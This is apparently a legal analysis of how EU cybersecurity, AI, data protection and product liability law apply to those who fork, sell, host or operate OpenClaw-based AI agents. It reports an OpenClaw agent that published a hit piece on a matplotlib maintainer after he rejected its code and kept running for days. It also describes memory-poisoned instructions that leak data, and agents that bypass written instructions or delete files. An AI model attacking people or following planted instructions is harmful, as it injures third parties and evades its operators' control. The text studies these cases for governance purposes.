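Article 32(5) lets manufacturers of open-source products assess even important products themselves if they publish the technical documentation when the product goes on the market. This gives a commercial forker a reason to keep the code open, since a closed fork would not qualify. However, the documentation includes the risk assessment, which competitors and attackers could read. The rule also offers little benefit to a company whose agent is not an important product, since the company can already assess it without outside review.

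### Why private forks are expensive

A private fork is a modified copy that a company keeps to itself. The company may want a feature that the upstream maintainers have refused, or may not want competitors to see its changes. As with any fork, the company has to keep its copy up to date with upstream fixes, and no outside users will notice its mistakes.

Companies had these costs before the CRA, but they could avoid some of them by falling behind on maintenance. Under the CRA, a manufacturer will have to keep its risk assessment and list of components up to date, and deal with flaws for the whole support period.

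The Linux Foundation (2026) puts the average cost of private forks at $258,000 per organisation and release cycle. Its *The CRA Readiness Reality* (2026) reports about 60 hours of work per fork and more than 11,000 hours in total at organisations with over 5,000 employees. At $100 an hour, each fork would cost $6,000, so $258,000 would pay for about 43 forks, and 11,000 hours would cover more than 180. A start-up with one private fork of OpenClaw should therefore expect a much smaller bill, although OpenClaw's rapid changes could push the cost well above the average per fork.

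These figures measure the work of maintaining forks, not the added cost of complying with the CRA. Two thirds of the respondents were unfamiliar with the Act, so probably few of them were doing much to comply with it. The Linux Foundation also has an interest in the result, because it hosts projects that benefit when companies contribute upstream. Its conclusion is still plausible, because a company that gets its change accepted upstream no longer has to reapply it to every new version, and the CRA makes each reapplication more expensive.

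The same survey found that 51% of organisations passively rely on upstream projects for security fixes. Under the CRA, a manufacturer can continue to use upstream fixes, but it remains responsible if a fix is late or never comes.

### Does the Act encourage firms to fork and stop cooperating?

The exception for forks seems to encourage forking, because a company that forks a component and stops relying on its maintainer no longer has to report flaws or share fixes. *Upstreaming patches and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Huehn) describes a room full of lawyers discussing what to do about a project that has disappeared or become inactive. The popular answer was to fork it, put the fix in the fork "and be done with it".

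That advice is reasonable for an abandoned project, where there is nobody to cooperate with. Forking an active project would be unlikely to save effort. Reporting a flaw and sending a fix the company has already written might take an afternoon, while doing the upstream maintainers' work for five years could take a whole team. The exception also stops applying if the company keeps taking upstream fixes, as most forkers of a fast-moving project would want to do.

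The worry is more convincing for companies that have already split from upstream for other reasons. They may find flaws in old code that the original project still uses, and the Act does not require them to tell that project. A duty to report flaws in shared code, whoever now maintains the copy, would have been better for everyone else. But it would have been hard to apply to forks that split off years ago, because the forker might not know which flaws the two projects still share.

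Companies also have a small incentive to keep a fork private, because a company that publishes and supports one could become its steward. The Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the Commission did not exempt organisations that give only incidental support. Huehn thinks publishing a repaired copy of an inactive project probably does not make a company a steward, and the definition supports this view because it requires sustained support. A steward's duties are light and should not deter many companies, but a cautious legal department may advise against publishing.

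The Act probably will not cause many new forks of active projects, because it makes maintaining a fork more expensive and makes it only slightly cheaper to stop cooperating.

### The forker and the company in the invented chain

If the forker earns nothing from the fork, they have no duties, and taking 20 days to adopt the maintainer's fix is not a breach. If they sell it under its new name, they are the manufacturer of the whole fork under Article 3(13), including the flawed code the maintainer wrote. An authority could then ask why the forker took 20 days to adopt a public fix. The forker would also have to report any new flaws they found to the original maintainer, because they still rely on upstream for fixes.

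The company is the manufacturer of the desktop product whether or not the forker earns anything. It chose the fork, put its own brand on the result and charged for it. The forker's delay is not a complete defence, because the company's duty covers every component and the fix was public from day 0. The company's own delay of another 40 days after the forker adopted the fix is even harder to excuse.

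The Act does not set a number of days for fixing a flaw. An authority would look at how serious the flaw was, how much testing the fix needed, and whether the company warned customers or offered a workaround. If the company knew about the flaw before day 45 and did nothing, its case would be very weak, because a manufacturer that knows its product does not comply must act immediately. If it did not know, the authority would ask why its checks had missed a public advisory.

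The company may also have to report the loss as a severe incident, even though nobody attacked the customer. Unlike an actively exploited flaw, a severe incident does not require an attacker, and an agent that deletes important files has arguably failed to protect them. The company would then have 24 hours to report it, starting when it was reasonably certain of what had happened.

If the events took place in December 2026, reporting would be the only one of these duties in force. The company would have to tell the authorities about a severe incident, but the CRA would not yet require it to have installed the fix.

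## What is owed by those who host or operate a copy?

A firm that runs an agent on its own servers and lets customers use it only through a website generally has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). This leaves a large gap because customers cannot install security fixes themselves. The EU's cybersecurity directive NIS2, its AI Act and its data protection law each cover part of the gap. Some of these rules also apply to the businesses and individuals who operate an agent.

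### Software that stays on the server

Under the Commission's final guidance, as Orrick summarises it, the CRA covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive to operate on their side, but usually not software that runs remotely. A company that puts a fork in a desktop installer is therefore its manufacturer, while a company that runs the same fork on a server and sells logins is not. The host should also not count as the manufacturer if customers reach the agent through WhatsApp or Telegram, because it does not supply those apps.

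The exception is "remote data processing". A server counts as part of a product if it processes data at a distance, the product's manufacturer developed the server's software or is responsible for it, and the product could not perform one of its functions without the server. For example, if the host also offers a phone app that sends tasks to the agent, the app is a product that can do very little without the server, so the host has to secure both. Customers who use only the website also benefit if they share that server.

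The host's obligations are less clear if it runs somebody else's fork unchanged. The CRA's recitals exclude cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, and a host could argue that the forker designed the agent. The argument is weak if the host selected the model, changed the default settings and built its own service around the fork, as most hosts would.

A host can easily end up supplying a product as well as a service. Moonshot's Kimi service, for example, can also connect to OpenClaw on the user's own computer. If Moonshot supplies software for that connection, that software could be a product under the CRA even if the cloud service alone is not.

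### What NIS2 requires of hosts

NIS2, or Directive (EU) 2022/2555, sets security duties for organisations in listed sectors, including cloud computing. Member states implement it through national law. It mostly applies to organisations with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10 million in both annual turnover and assets. The recitals count software offered as an online service as cloud computing, so a hosted agent will often qualify. A host that rents one fixed server to each customer could dispute this, because the definition requires a "scalable and elastic" pool of shared computing resources.

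A host that NIS2 covers must analyse its risks, prepare for incidents, control access, check its suppliers and handle vulnerabilities in the systems it runs. Its management must approve and oversee these measures. After a significant incident, the host must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. Member states must set maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for large cloud providers, and €7 million or 1.4% for medium-sized ones. A host outside the EU that offers its service there must appoint a representative.

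NIS2 gives customers less protection than the CRA does. It doesn't require the host to promise a support period, list the agent's components or assess the agent before launching it. But handling vulnerabilities is one of its required measures, so an authority could ask why a host hadn't installed a published OpenClaw fix.

NIS2 does not apply to most small hosts. This matters for agents because one developer with rented servers can serve thousands of subscribers. The company that rents out the servers may be subject to NIS2, but it secures the machines and has no reason to know that one of them runs an old copy of OpenClaw. The directive also does not cover most operators, such as recruitment firms, law offices and private individuals, because they are not in a listed sector.

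### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides responsibility by role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A host that offers a fork as its own branded agent is normally the provider, and a business that subscribes to it is a deployer. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both provider and deployer.

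A framework without a model may not be an AI system, because the definition requires a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the language model performs that inference. A hosted agent with a model connected clearly qualifies.

### How far the open-source exemption goes

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption ends if somebody supplies the system or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or if the system falls under Article 5, which bans certain practices, or Article 50, which sets transparency duties.

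Article 50 removes much of the exemption's value for agents. Since August 2, 2026, a provider has had to let people know that they are dealing with an AI, and to label whatever the AI generates with marks that software can detect, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. The duty to tell people covers an agent that answers strangers' messages, whatever its licence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add the marks.

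A new ban in Article 5 began to apply on the same day. It covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the ban without intending that use if its system predictably produces such material without significant technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals take into account that someone who releases open-source software has less control over it afterwards. A redeployer who removed the filters from an image-generating agent would have a much weaker excuse.

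A company that sells a closed product built on MIT-licensed code cannot use the exemption, because it has not released its own system under an open licence. Recital 103 also excludes monetised AI components from open-source exemptions, including those monetised through technical support. A project that sells optional support could therefore be non-commercial under the Commission's reading of the CRA and still lose its exemption under the AI Act.

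Losing the exemption often makes little difference. For an assistant that is not high-risk, the remaining duties are mainly transparency duties and a duty to support AI literacy among staff.

### How an operator becomes the provider

Under *Article 25* of the EU AI Act, anyone who puts their name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards, becomes its provider. So does anyone who gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Renaming a general-purpose assistant does not trigger this article, but a commercial rebrand brings a manufacturer's full duties under the CRA. The parties to a rebrand of a high-risk system can agree by contract who carries out the provider's duties.

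The rule on new purposes matters most for agents, because an employee may be able to change an agent's purpose by writing a paragraph of instructions, without any programming. Read literally, the rule applies only if somebody has already placed the system on the market or put it into service, and a volunteer may have done neither. But a firm that combines a volunteer's framework with a model and uses the result has arguably developed its own AI system, which would make it the provider under the ordinary definition.

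Agents that change themselves are harder to classify. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts while it runs cannot currently comply if nobody can trace the drift. It recommends that providers begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is sensible for OpenClaw derivatives, which store memories and may edit their own instructions.

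When a new provider takes over, the original one is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new one. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing, and they make failure to help punishable by fines. An original provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which a forker could do with a sentence in the README.

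Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with those who supply its parts. Suppliers of free and open-source tools, services, processes and components are exempt. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, even open ones, and it doesn't mention "AI system", which is on the list of things that require an agreement. A framework without a model should count as a tool or component, but a free download that includes a model might not.

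### Dates and guidance

The duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, the date is August 2, 2028. Article 25 is postponed to the same dates.

Systems lawfully put into service before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. Agents may lose this exemption soon, because a change of model could end it and OpenClaw changes quickly. Ordinary security fixes should not count as design changes, but a firm that installs new features with them could lose the exemption without noticing.

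The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on May 19. Guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, which would matter more to forkers, were still in preparation that June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from CERRE, a Brussels research centre. The Digital Omnibus mentions agents only in a list of technologies that testing bodies use when they apply for official status.

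### A recruitment firm that screens applicants

Suppose a recruitment firm installs a free general-purpose fork on its own server, leaves the code unchanged and connects the fork to a commercial language model. The firm instructs the agent to read job applications, score each from one to ten and reject everyone below five.

The fork was not high-risk, because its publisher offered it as a general assistant. The list of high-risk systems in Annex III of the EU AI Act includes those for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the firm's instructions make the agent high-risk and make the firm its provider. The firm is also the deployer because it uses the agent.

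| Party | Position under the AI Act | Main consequence from December 2, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment firm | Provider and deployer | Must manage risks, document and assess the system, keep logs, ensure human oversight and inform applicants |
| Forker and original maintainer | Suppliers of a free open-source tool | Need no written agreement with the firm |
| Model supplier | Supplier of a general-purpose AI model | Must agree in writing what information and help it will give |

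The firm might add a recruiter to approve each rejection, but the law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so providing it cannot exempt a system from those requirements. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception for systems that do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. An agent that only converts CVs into one format might qualify, but one that scores people would not, because the exception excludes systems that profile individuals.

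If the forker advertises the fork as a way to sort applicants, the forker would instead be the provider of a high-risk system and would lose the open-source exemption, while the firm would be only a deployer. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* explains that simply excluding a use in the terms of service may not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category.

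If the firm starts screening in December 2026, none of the high-risk duties will apply yet. Applicants who believe the agent treated them unfairly would have to rely on discrimination law and data protection law.

### The operator's duties under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no open-source exemption and already applies in full. Its main duties fall on the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data. The recruitment firm is the controller of its applicants' data. It must have a legal basis for using the data, tell applicants what it does with their data, and keep that data secure. It would probably also have to assess the risks to applicants before it starts processing their data.

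Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect people, and automatically rejecting a job applicant is a clear example. The restriction may still apply if a recruiter approves every low-score rejection without reviewing it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it.

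A host that stores and processes data for business customers is normally their processor. It must have a contract with them, follow their instructions and secure the data. If it uses the data for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use. The original maintainers are usually neither, because they publish code and never handle the data.

Operators may not realise how much data leaves their machines. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns that OpenClaw may automatically send messages, files and emails to an outside model supplier as context. An EU business would need a contract with that supplier and, if the supplier is abroad, a lawful way to transfer the data.

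Losing data can also be a breach, because the GDPR's definition includes accidental destruction. If the customer in the invented chain is a business and the files it lost held other people's personal data, it may have to notify an authority within 72 hours, even though it did not write the flaw and could not fix it.

Someone who uses an agent for purely personal or household activities is exempt from the GDPR, even if the agent reads emails from hundreds of people. The AI Act has a similar exemption for deployers. Under the GDPR's recitals, companies that provide the means for this processing must still comply, so a host cannot rely on its subscribers' exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice refused the exemption to a woman who had put information about her colleagues on a public website. A person whose agent writes a public blog about named people is in a similar position.

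### What Singapore asks of deployers

IMDA's case study, published on May 14, 2026, applies Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents to OpenClaw and does not allocate legal liability. Nearly all of its advice is for the people who deploy and use the software. They should understand the risks and be ready to add protections themselves, because OpenClaw has few built in. Organisations should make particular people accountable for approving what the agent does, and should train employees to use it responsibly.

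The necessary safeguards depend on where the agent runs. IMDA distinguishes personal experiments, internal business use and services open to customers or the public, and expects more protection as the risk rises. It advises against using OpenClaw "in its open-source form" for critical systems or sensitive data. For other uses, its main recommendations are:

- **Access:** Run the agent on a separate device or cloud machine, with its own accounts and only the permissions it needs. Several agents with narrow jobs are safer than one that can do everything.
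- **Approval:** Require a human to approve payments, deletions of critical data, messages sent on the organisation's behalf and changes to live software. Enforce this outside the agent where possible, because it may forget or bypass a written instruction.
- **Shutdown:** Keep the off switch, network limits and logging in a system that the agent cannot change.
- **Records:** Save logs permanently. By default, OpenClaw keeps them in a temporary folder that the computer clears when it restarts.
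- **Maintenance:** Install security fixes promptly, and rebuild the agent from a clean copy after an attack.

Rebuilding is necessary because an attacker can hide instructions in the agent's long-term memory. In IMDA's example, two stored instructions look harmless separately but together leak financial data. One is to collect the data in one place, and the other is to copy any such collection to an outside backup.

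The advice on approvals and deletion applies well to the invented chain. IMDA suggests asking an agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it shows a preview and waits for approval. A customer who had set up and tested such a check might have kept the files even though the company fixed the flaw late, provided the flaw didn't bypass the check.

Much of the rest is beyond an ordinary user. Few hobbyists, for example, will build a separate service that supplies passwords to the agent one request at a time. IMDA's advice on critical systems is also convenient for vendors such as Microsoft and Tencent, which contributed experience to the study and have products based on OpenClaw. A commercial version may well have better controls, but 360's study found flaws in commercial derivatives too. IMDA asks little of the companies that package the software, although they choose the default settings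 that most users keep.

### An attack from an anonymous operator

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, posting as crabby-rathbun, offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), a software developer writing that week, reports that the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the request and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him.

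Shambaugh describes the case himself in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He collected the agent account's public activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. Secondhand reports need some care because Ars Technica withdrew an article about the case that attributed AI-generated quotations to him.

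The operator later came forward anonymously. In the statement The Shamblog quotes, the operator describes running an OpenClaw agent on an isolated virtual machine and denies ordering the post or reading it before publication. The agent had instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are one victim's estimates, and nobody has verified the operator's story. The activity record is good evidence of automation, but it cannot show whether someone privately messaged the agent before it published the attack.

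The operator had followed some of the advice that IMDA would give three months later. The agent had its own machine and accounts, which protected the operator's data but did not necessarily protect anyone else. The operator had not required approval for public posts and had told the agent to answer comments without asking.

Because the operator was anonymous, Shambaugh could do little more than publish a reply and ask whoever was responsible to stop. The agent kept running for six days after the attack. The operator had also switched between models from several suppliers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's eventual apology, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

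The operator may have been traceable. GitHub, the model suppliers and any company that hosted the virtual machine may have payment details or connection records, which a court could order them to disclose. Getting such an order takes time and money, and someone running an open model on a home computer would leave fewer records.

Even a named operator might dispute how much of the blame is theirs. OpenClaw's default personality file includes text inviting the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when two of the more combative lines had appeared. A saved history of the file would have shown who wrote them. A hobbyist in this position would probably have no deployer duties under the EU's AI Act. The GDPR would be more useful to the victim, because its exemption for household activities is hard to apply to publishing an attack on a named person.

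### Would agent identifiers help?

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and that require platforms to enforce this. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed something similar before OpenClaw existed. It recommends giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, so that investigators can tell which one caused an incident and whether an outsider had hijacked it. A name is not enough because any attacker can copy it.

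*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which tells one AI from another. Thick identification is difficult when agents can copy, split and merge. Thin identification would have been enough for Shambaugh, because he needed to know who could turn the agent off, not whether it was still the same agent after it edited its instructions.

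Forks make thick identification harder. The newsletter AI Frontiers proposes a system that would record an agent's ancestry as people fork, clone or merge it, while limiting the personal data it collects. If the record included software versions, investigators could check whether a harmful agent contained a known flaw and who supplied that version. The record should not be public, though, because attackers could use it to find agents with old code.

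Other proposals add financial responsibility. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, would register agents in a system modelled on company law, with limited liability as an incentive to join. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of an article that borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships and trucks. The article's proposal would require registration, proof of financial responsibility and a way to suspend an agent, because existing liability rules fail when nobody can find a developer or deployer.

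Registration is harder to enforce for agents than for aircraft, which are expensive, hard to copy and easy to keep on the ground. Anyone can copy an agent framework in seconds, and a forker can delete any code that reports an identifier. The people who most need identifying are the least likely to register. Identifiers could therefore work only if the companies that agents depend on refused to deal with unregistered agents. GitHub could require any account run by an agent to name a responsible person, and could keep that name confidential unless a court ordered its release. Model suppliers and hosts could do the same.

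This would catch careless operators better than determined ones, who could pretend to be human or run everything themselves. It would also create a new store of personal data and make life harder for people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A rule limited to agents that post or trade in public would avoid some of these problems, and it would have covered the matplotlib case. But an identifier only helps to find the operator, and does not settle how much of the harm came from the operator's instructions, the fork or the original code.

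### The hosting firm in the invented chain

The hosting firm in the invented chain runs the same fork as the desktop product's seller, but its duties depend on what it provides to subscribers rather than on the flaw. If subscribers use only a website, the firm is generally outside the CRA. If it also gives them an app that relies on the server, it is probably the manufacturer of both, and most of its duties begin in December 2027.

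NIS2 probably applies if the firm is medium-sized or larger. An authority could then ask how the firm tracks vulnerabilities and why it had not installed a fix that was public from day 0. The forker's delay would be only a partial answer, as it is for the company under the CRA. A host with ten employees would normally have no duties under NIS2.

Under the AI Act, the firm is the provider if it offers the agent under its own name. It must meet the transparency rules, but it has no high-risk duties as long as it offers a general assistant. If a subscriber starts using the agent to screen job applicants, the subscriber becomes the provider of that high-risk system. The firm would then have to help the subscriber comply, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses. The open-source relief would not apply to the firm, because it sells a service.

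The GDPR is the main one of these laws that requires a small host with only a website to deal with the flaw. The firm must secure its subscribers' personal data to a standard that suits the risk, and an agent that can read people's email needs strong protection. An authority could fault the firm for leaving a serious, publicly known flaw unfixed, even if nobody had exploited it. If the firm finds that an outsider used the flaw to read subscribers' data, it must tell its business customers without undue delay. It normally has 72 hours to notify the authority of a breach involving data it controls itself.

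## Who pays in the EU when a defective copy causes harm?

Usually the company that sold the copy pays, even if it was careful. A private person who suffers harm can claim from that company under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, but not from a volunteer who wrote the faulty code and earned nothing from it. A business that loses its files can't claim under the directive and has to rely on its contract or national law.

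*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs these claims and replaces a directive from 1985. It treats software as a "product", whether customers install it or use it over the internet, which lawyers had long disagreed about under the old directive. Under the new directive, the claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault.

### When and where the new rules apply

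The directive covers products first placed on the EU market after December 8, 2026. The original wording was "after December 9", while the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on December 9. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

How the date applies to software is less clear. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) dates every copy of a version from the day the manufacturer first offered it. If courts followed the same rule, an agent released in November 2026 would stay under the old law even for someone who downloaded it in January 2027. A later update that substantially modified the agent would bring it under the new law.

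Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other states had drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since finished too. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the German parliament passed the law on October 8, but that Austria still had no government bill five days before the deadline.

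In a country that is late transposing the new directive, the law based on the 1985 directive stays in force. An injured person generally cannot rely on an untransposed directive against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with the new directive as far as the law's wording allows. A court might therefore accept that software is a product, but it would have more difficulty finding a right to compensation for lost data in a statute that covers only injury and damage to property. The victim might be able to claim compensation from the state for missing the deadline. The law of the customer's country usually applies if the product was marketed there, so a German company could face the new rules at home and the old ones in Austria.

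### The volunteer is exempt, but the seller is not

Article 2(2) of the directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Under recital 14, contributing to such software does not make it available on the market, and neither does putting it in a public repository without a commercial purpose. Non-profit organisations are also outside the directive in principle. As under the CRA, charging for the software ends the exemption, and supplying it in exchange for personal data can end it too.

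Unlike the CRA, the directive has no separate category for stewards. The Commission's lenient guidance on donations and optional paid support applies only to the CRA. A court might well follow it when applying the directive, but a project that earns a lot from support can't be certain of that. A foundation such as OpenClaw's is probably exempt as long as it does not supply the software commercially.

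Software can be commercial even when it is free. Januschewsky, a communications professional who builds his own software tools, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would count as non-commercial, because the business context probably matters more than the price. Recital 26 supports that view, since it covers free products supplied as part of a sponsoring campaign. A company that gives away a fork to attract paying customers should therefore expect to be liable if a defect in the fork causes harm.

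Under recital 15, a manufacturer that integrates volunteer code into a commercial product is liable for the code's defects, and the volunteer is not. Osborne Clarke reads the rule the same way. The directive should also cover a company that sells an unchanged copy, because recital 14 applies it to software supplied for a price. That should defeat any argument that the copy is exempt because volunteers developed the code outside any business and Article 2(2) excludes software "developed *or* supplied" that way. Anyone who puts their own name on a product also counts as its manufacturer.

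This division is reasonable because the seller earns money from the code and can insure against claims. But people who download a free framework directly from volunteers cannot claim compensation from anyone under the directive.

### Which losses count?

Only natural persons have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has compensated someone can take over the claim. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, which excludes many of the things that can go wrong with an agent.

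| What the agent does | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Deletes private files that have no backup | Yes |
| Deletes files that the owner also uses for work | No |
| Damages a computer used both at home and for work | Yes |
| Causes physical injury or a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Leaks private emails | No, though data protection law may give a claim |
| Makes a bad investment or sends money to a fraudster | Generally no, because the loss is purely financial |
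| Treats a job applicant unfairly | No, though discrimination law may give a claim |

The second and third rows differ because, according to Recital 22, legislators feared an excessive number of lawsuits. Property is excluded only if its owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, but data is excluded if it has any professional use. A freelancer whose agent wipes a laptop could therefore recover nothing for a client's documents. The freelancer could still claim for family photographs on the same disk if a court considered each file separately, which seems the more natural reading.

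The destruction of data also has to cause a loss. If the owner has a backup or can download the files again at no cost, there may be nothing to compensate. Otherwise the claim includes the cost of recovering or restoring them. Photographs that nobody can recover may have little market value, so any payment could depend on whether national law allows compensation for distress. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deduction for property damage has gone, which helps claimants.

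### Proving that an agent was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how the seller presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, how it works with other products, and whether it can learn new behaviour after the sale. A security vulnerability can be a defect.

The European Law Institute, an independent legal research body, argues in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) that a court can judge software by what it does, without examining the code or comparing it with a better version, which would help claimants considerably. But the institute also notes that some software errors are unavoidable, so causing damage does not prove that a program was defective. National courts will have to decide how much safety people can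 expect. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, doubts that this will be easy for programs that learn: "It is difficult enough to prove defectiveness for a normal product."

If a claim is plausible, a court can help the claimant prove it by ordering the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of known flaws, and to present it in an understandable form. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. The company can ask for evidence too, and with a desktop agent the best evidence may be on the customer's computer. With OpenClaw's default settings, a customer who restarts the computer after an accident may lose the record of what the agent did.

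The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose evidence it has to disclose
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent that kind of damage, which should include the CRA's security requirements once they apply
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

Once the claimant proves a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. In technically complex cases, a claimant who would face "excessive difficulties" despite the disclosure only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

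If an agent deletes a folder when its user asked for a summary, that looks close to an obvious malfunction. If the instruction was more ambiguous, such as "tidy this up", a claimant would probably need the broader rule. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's general ban on national variations.

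In *Product Liability Directive*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) welcomes the open-source exemption but calls the directive a lost opportunity, partly because it does not make companies prove that their products were safe. It also objects to the development-risk defence, which protects a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Companies hold most of the data and computing power for AI safety research, so ICCL fears that the defence could discourage them from looking for problems. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the company itself knew, which reduces this disincentive but doesn't remove it. Finland excludes the defence altogether.

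### Forks, modifications and updates

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it commercially is liable as its manufacturer. To decide whether a change is substantial, the directive uses the test in the relevant safety law, if there is one. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a similar test in the EU's general guide to product rules.

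A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect. This defence could protect a company that adds an email feature to another firm's commercial agent and is then sued over a defect in the original file manager. It does not seem to help a company that sells a fork of a volunteer's framework. As under the CRA, the volunteer never placed the framework on the market, so the company is the fork's manufacturer in its own right and is liable for inherited flaws too.

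A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Software companies often can't use this defence, because the directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. During that time, the manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by a lack of updates needed for safety, even though the directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates.

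The limits of a manufacturer's control are already disputed. When Germany drafted its law, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, objected that the draft went further than the directive. It argued that the cause of the defect, such as a missing update, must itself be within the manufacturer's control. This could matter if a fix depends on an upstream project. But a company that copies open-source code can usually write or commission its own fix, so it should rarely be able to say that the update was beyond its control. It has a better argument if it supplied the update and the customer didn't install it.

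A company might try to shorten its liability by making a product it cannot update. The product would still have whatever defects it had at the time of sale, and from December 2027 the CRA's duty to fix flaws would make this approach hard to defend.

Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right normally expires ten years after the product went on the market or was last substantially modified.

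### Hosted agents

A host that offers an agent only through a website is generally outside the CRA, but it may still have to pay for harm. The directive covers software as a service but excludes genuine services. The European Law Institute suggests distinguishing them by who is really using the software, based on who chooses it, who decides when to run it, who gives it instructions and who checks its output. On this test, a consumer chatbot is a product, while a tax adviser who uses a program to prepare a client's return provides a service.

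Most hosted agents look like products under this test, because subscribers choose the agent, give it tasks and check the results. A company whose own staff run an agent to manage customers' travel bookings looks more like a service provider. It could still be liable as a manufacturer if it developed the agent for its own use. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on these questions.

### When the seller is outside the EU

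Many agents come from American or Chinese companies. The manufacturer remains liable wherever it is based, but suing it may be slow and a judgment may be hard to enforce. The directive therefore also lets the injured person claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a company that stores, packs or ships the product can be liable, but downloaded software rarely passes through such a company.

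A distributor is liable if the customer asks it to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. An online marketplace has the same duty only if it would lead an average consumer to believe that it supplies the product itself or that the seller acts under its authority. An app store that clearly names the developer will probably not be liable.

A foreign company that sells an agent from its own website may have no importer or distributor. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that non-EU providers of AI agents must designate a responsible person in the EU under market surveillance rules. If the provider gives that person a written mandate, the customer could probably claim compensation from that person. If the provider ignores this duty, the customer may have nobody in the EU to sue. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases,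 but they don't have to.

### If another company's model made the mistake

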